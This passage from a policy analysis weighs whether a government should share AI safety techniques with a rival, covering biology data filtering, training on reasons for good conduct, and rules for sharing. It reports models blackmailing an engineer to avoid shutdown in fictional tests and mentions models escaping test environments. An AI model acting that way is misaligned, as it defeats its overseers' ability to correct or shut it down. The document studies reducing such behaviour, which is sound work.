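The measured spillover to general capability is close to zero. A developer could use the same filter to select other text, such as clear mathematical writing, and better data can improve a model a great deal. But developers already sort their training text for quality, so a rival's engineers would learn very little from a simple two-stage filter.

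The form of sharing matters more, because a filter that recognises dangerous documents can also be used to collect them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that obtaining good data could become an attacker's main obstacle. Their own attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, while the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the dataset of filtered text, and a government could sensibly do the same.

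The safety benefit is harder to judge. The method suits companies that publish their weights, as DeepSeek and Zhipu do, but nobody knows whether they would adopt it. The test models were also small and trained on relatively little text, and an AI agent that can search the web may find information it was not trained on. These doubts do not change the decision, because the sharing state loses almost nothing by sharing the paper and code, even if the benefit is small.

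### Training a model on the reasons for good conduct

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. Some, for example, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced this behaviour.

Researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. Harmful behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples with instructions that led the model to explain its ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. This reduced the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data.

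Three million tokens from a quite different dataset matched the result from about 85 million tokens of the earlier kind. In this dataset, a user rather than the AI faces the dilemma and asks for advice. Claude drafts a reply and then rewrites it to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The rewriting was essential, since without it the rate was 19%.

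In other experiments, the team trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. Training on both cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, and improvements from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning. The experiments mostly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that undocumented details may matter for other developers.

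A reviewer could measure direct spillover by running capability benchmarks before and after the training. Three million tokens of ethical advice would probably not make a model much better at mathematics. Spillover through commercial use is more worrying, because a bank won't give an agent access to its email if the agent might blackmail the staff. This training could remove a fault that keeps customers away, as RLHF did. It could also make an army more willing to use AI agents.

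Suppose a large commercial effect would bring the rival's systems forward by six months, and the government will tolerate an expected gain of up to one month. If the chance of that effect is 10%, the expected gain is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 months and the technique passes. At 25%, the expected gain is 1.5 months and the technique fails. But if the rival would have found the method on its own within three months, sharing can gain it at most three months, so the expected gain at 25% is 0.75 months and the technique passes.

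The verdict therefore depends on guesses about how quickly the rival would have caught up and how likely a large commercial effect is. There is some reason to think the rival would have caught up quickly, since Anthropic had already published its constitution in January 2026, DeepSeek trains models against its own written criteria, and a rival can copy some of the effect from Claude's answers. There is much less evidence about the chance of a large commercial effect, which experts badly misjudged for RLHF.

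Sharing only the idea, "teach the reasons as well as the behaviour", would be a poor compromise, because a developer who left out the rewriting step would lose most of the safety benefit. Sharing the finished dataset might be better. It contains little except advice about dilemmas, and the sharing state could keep the method of producing it private. However, a Chinese developer might not want a model with Anthropic's values. The choice no longer matters in practice for this technique, because Anthropic published the method in May 2026.

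| Technique | Most likely route to capability | Form to share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attesting computing | Shared tools | Complete design | Clear pass |
| Filtering biology | Reusing the filter on other data | Paper and code, without the dangerous text | Clear pass |
| Teaching reasons for conduct | Products fit to sell | Possibly the finished dataset | Depends on guesses |

A reviewer would also record different forecasts for the two techniques. For the biology filter, the reviewer might estimate a 1% chance that it gives any developer a compute-equivalent gain above 1.5 within two years. For the conduct training, a benchmark would miss the main risk. It would be better to estimate the chance that a third of companies using AI agents say, in a survey two years later, that they delayed buying one until this kind of misbehaviour became rare. Even that survey result would not show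 which technique had fixed the problem.

### Comparison with Bucknall and colleagues

Bucknall and colleagues rated four whole areas of research, rather than single techniques, on the four risks of cooperating with a rival.

| Area | Frontier advance | Differential advance | Sensitive information | Harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
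| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols here are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They carry little risk because they mostly record common knowledge, although states sometimes use standard-setting to favour their own companies. The researchers based their ratings on judgement, not measurement. They conclude that verification and protocols are easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, but that states need not avoid cooperating on the latter two.

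Their conclusion about verification matches the result for attesting computing. The spillover test covers only the first two columns, and no area scores worse than "minimal to moderate" in either. All the "moderate" ratings concern secrets or sabotage, so an ordinary security review may matter more for these four areas than a spillover estimate.

The four areas also leave out most of the hard cases. Data filtering and conduct training both change the model, as RLHF does, but neither falls under any of these areas. A government that read the table as a survey of all safety research would underestimate the spillover problem.

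An area's rating can also obscure large differences between its techniques. Bucknall and colleagues note that formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a specification, could reveal properties of the system that its developers did not know about. This could help them improve it, whereas counting operations would not. Among evaluations, a test for false or biased content exposes much less than a test of hacking ability. The two sides could also study how well monitoring systems work without testing each other's models directly.

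### RAND's preference for non-technical topics

RAND suggests the simpler rule of avoiding technical cooperation, which it considers safer. It recommends cooperating instead on subjects such as risk management frameworks, "red lines" for dangerous behaviour, and lessons from running a safety institute. The United States might gain more than it gives on some of these. In January 2025, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how to do it.

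This rule is easy to apply because nobody has to measure or forecast anything. It is also consistent with Bucknall and colleagues on protocols. But it would discourage cooperation on verification, which is highly technical and has almost no capability spillover. Two governments that followed the rule strictly could agree on a red line but have no shared way to check whether either had crossed it.

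The boundary between technical and non-technical subjects is also unclear in practice. Incident reporting is a non-technical subject, but a useful account of how a model escaped might describe the flaw in the test environment, the model's method of attack and the repair. The procedure would assess those details separately as a technical disclosure, while the reporting channel would pass easily.

### Whether the test removes the most useful work

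Of the three techniques, only the one that directly changes how an agent behaves might fail the test. This raises the serious objection that a strict test could pass only the work that matters least, because being reliable and following instructions make an AI system safer but are also what people want from it. Lucius Bushnaq made a similar argument about interpretability tools in 2023.

A strict test could block sharing that would benefit the sharing state overall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that compute attestation has a safety benefit of 1 to that state, the biology filter 2 and the conduct training 10. The first two have no spillover, while the conduct training has a spillover harm of 4. A government with a spillover threshold of 1 would share only the first two and gain 3. Sharing all three would give it a net gain of 13 − 4 = 9.

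The objection does not hold for all important safety work. A secure test environment might have stopped the escapes of July 2026, but customers never see it and it doesn't make models smarter. Tests for dangerous capabilities can also be very important without helping to sell a product, although they may fail the security review.

Withholding a technique may also sacrifice less safety than it seems to. If customers demand agents that behave well, a rival will soon work out the technique without help, so withholding it only briefly delays both the safety benefit and the capability gain. A strict test does the most harm when it blocks a valuable technique that is useful to customers but that the rival would take years to think of.

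A state could answer the objection by weighing the safety benefit against the spillover, as the net-value model does, instead of setting a fixed limit. This is the better rule in principle, and it gives the right answer in the example. But the state must then estimate the benefit as well as the spillover, and both estimates are uncertain. If the true benefit of the conduct training were 3 instead of 10, sharing it would leave the state worse off by 1.

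Another reply is to share the idea but withhold the code, as the United States did with its early weapon locks. This works when the idea provides most of the protection and the details provide most of the capability. Conduct training is closer to the reverse. With induction heads, the idea alone was enough to cause the spillover.

### Open or closed by default

The procedure can't settle every case, so a government also needs a rule for the rest. Under an *open by default* rule, laboratories publish safety research unless a reviewer identifies a specific harm, while under a *closed by default* rule they withhold it until a reviewer judges it safe to share.

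Openness suits a field in which most work is already public, and it lets reviewers spend their time on a few worrying techniques. However, it handles rare, large spillovers poorly. Under this approach, reviewers in 2017 would have released RLHF because they had no specific harm to point to.

A closed rule might have delayed RLHF, but only if every laboratory had obeyed it and reviewers had stayed suspicious after seeing InstructGPT's benchmark scores. It would also hold back many harmless techniques for each dangerous one and hinder verification research, which needs the rival to examine the tools.

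The open and closed rules give the same result for computing attestation and biology filtering once a reviewer has examined them. The choice of rule decides the outcome for techniques like the conduct training. An open rule would release it because a reviewer could not name a definite harm, while a closed rule would withhold it because the reviewer could not rule out a large commercial effect. A government could also set different rules for different kinds of research, with an open rule for verification and protocols and a short delay for training methods that fix a fault customers complain about.
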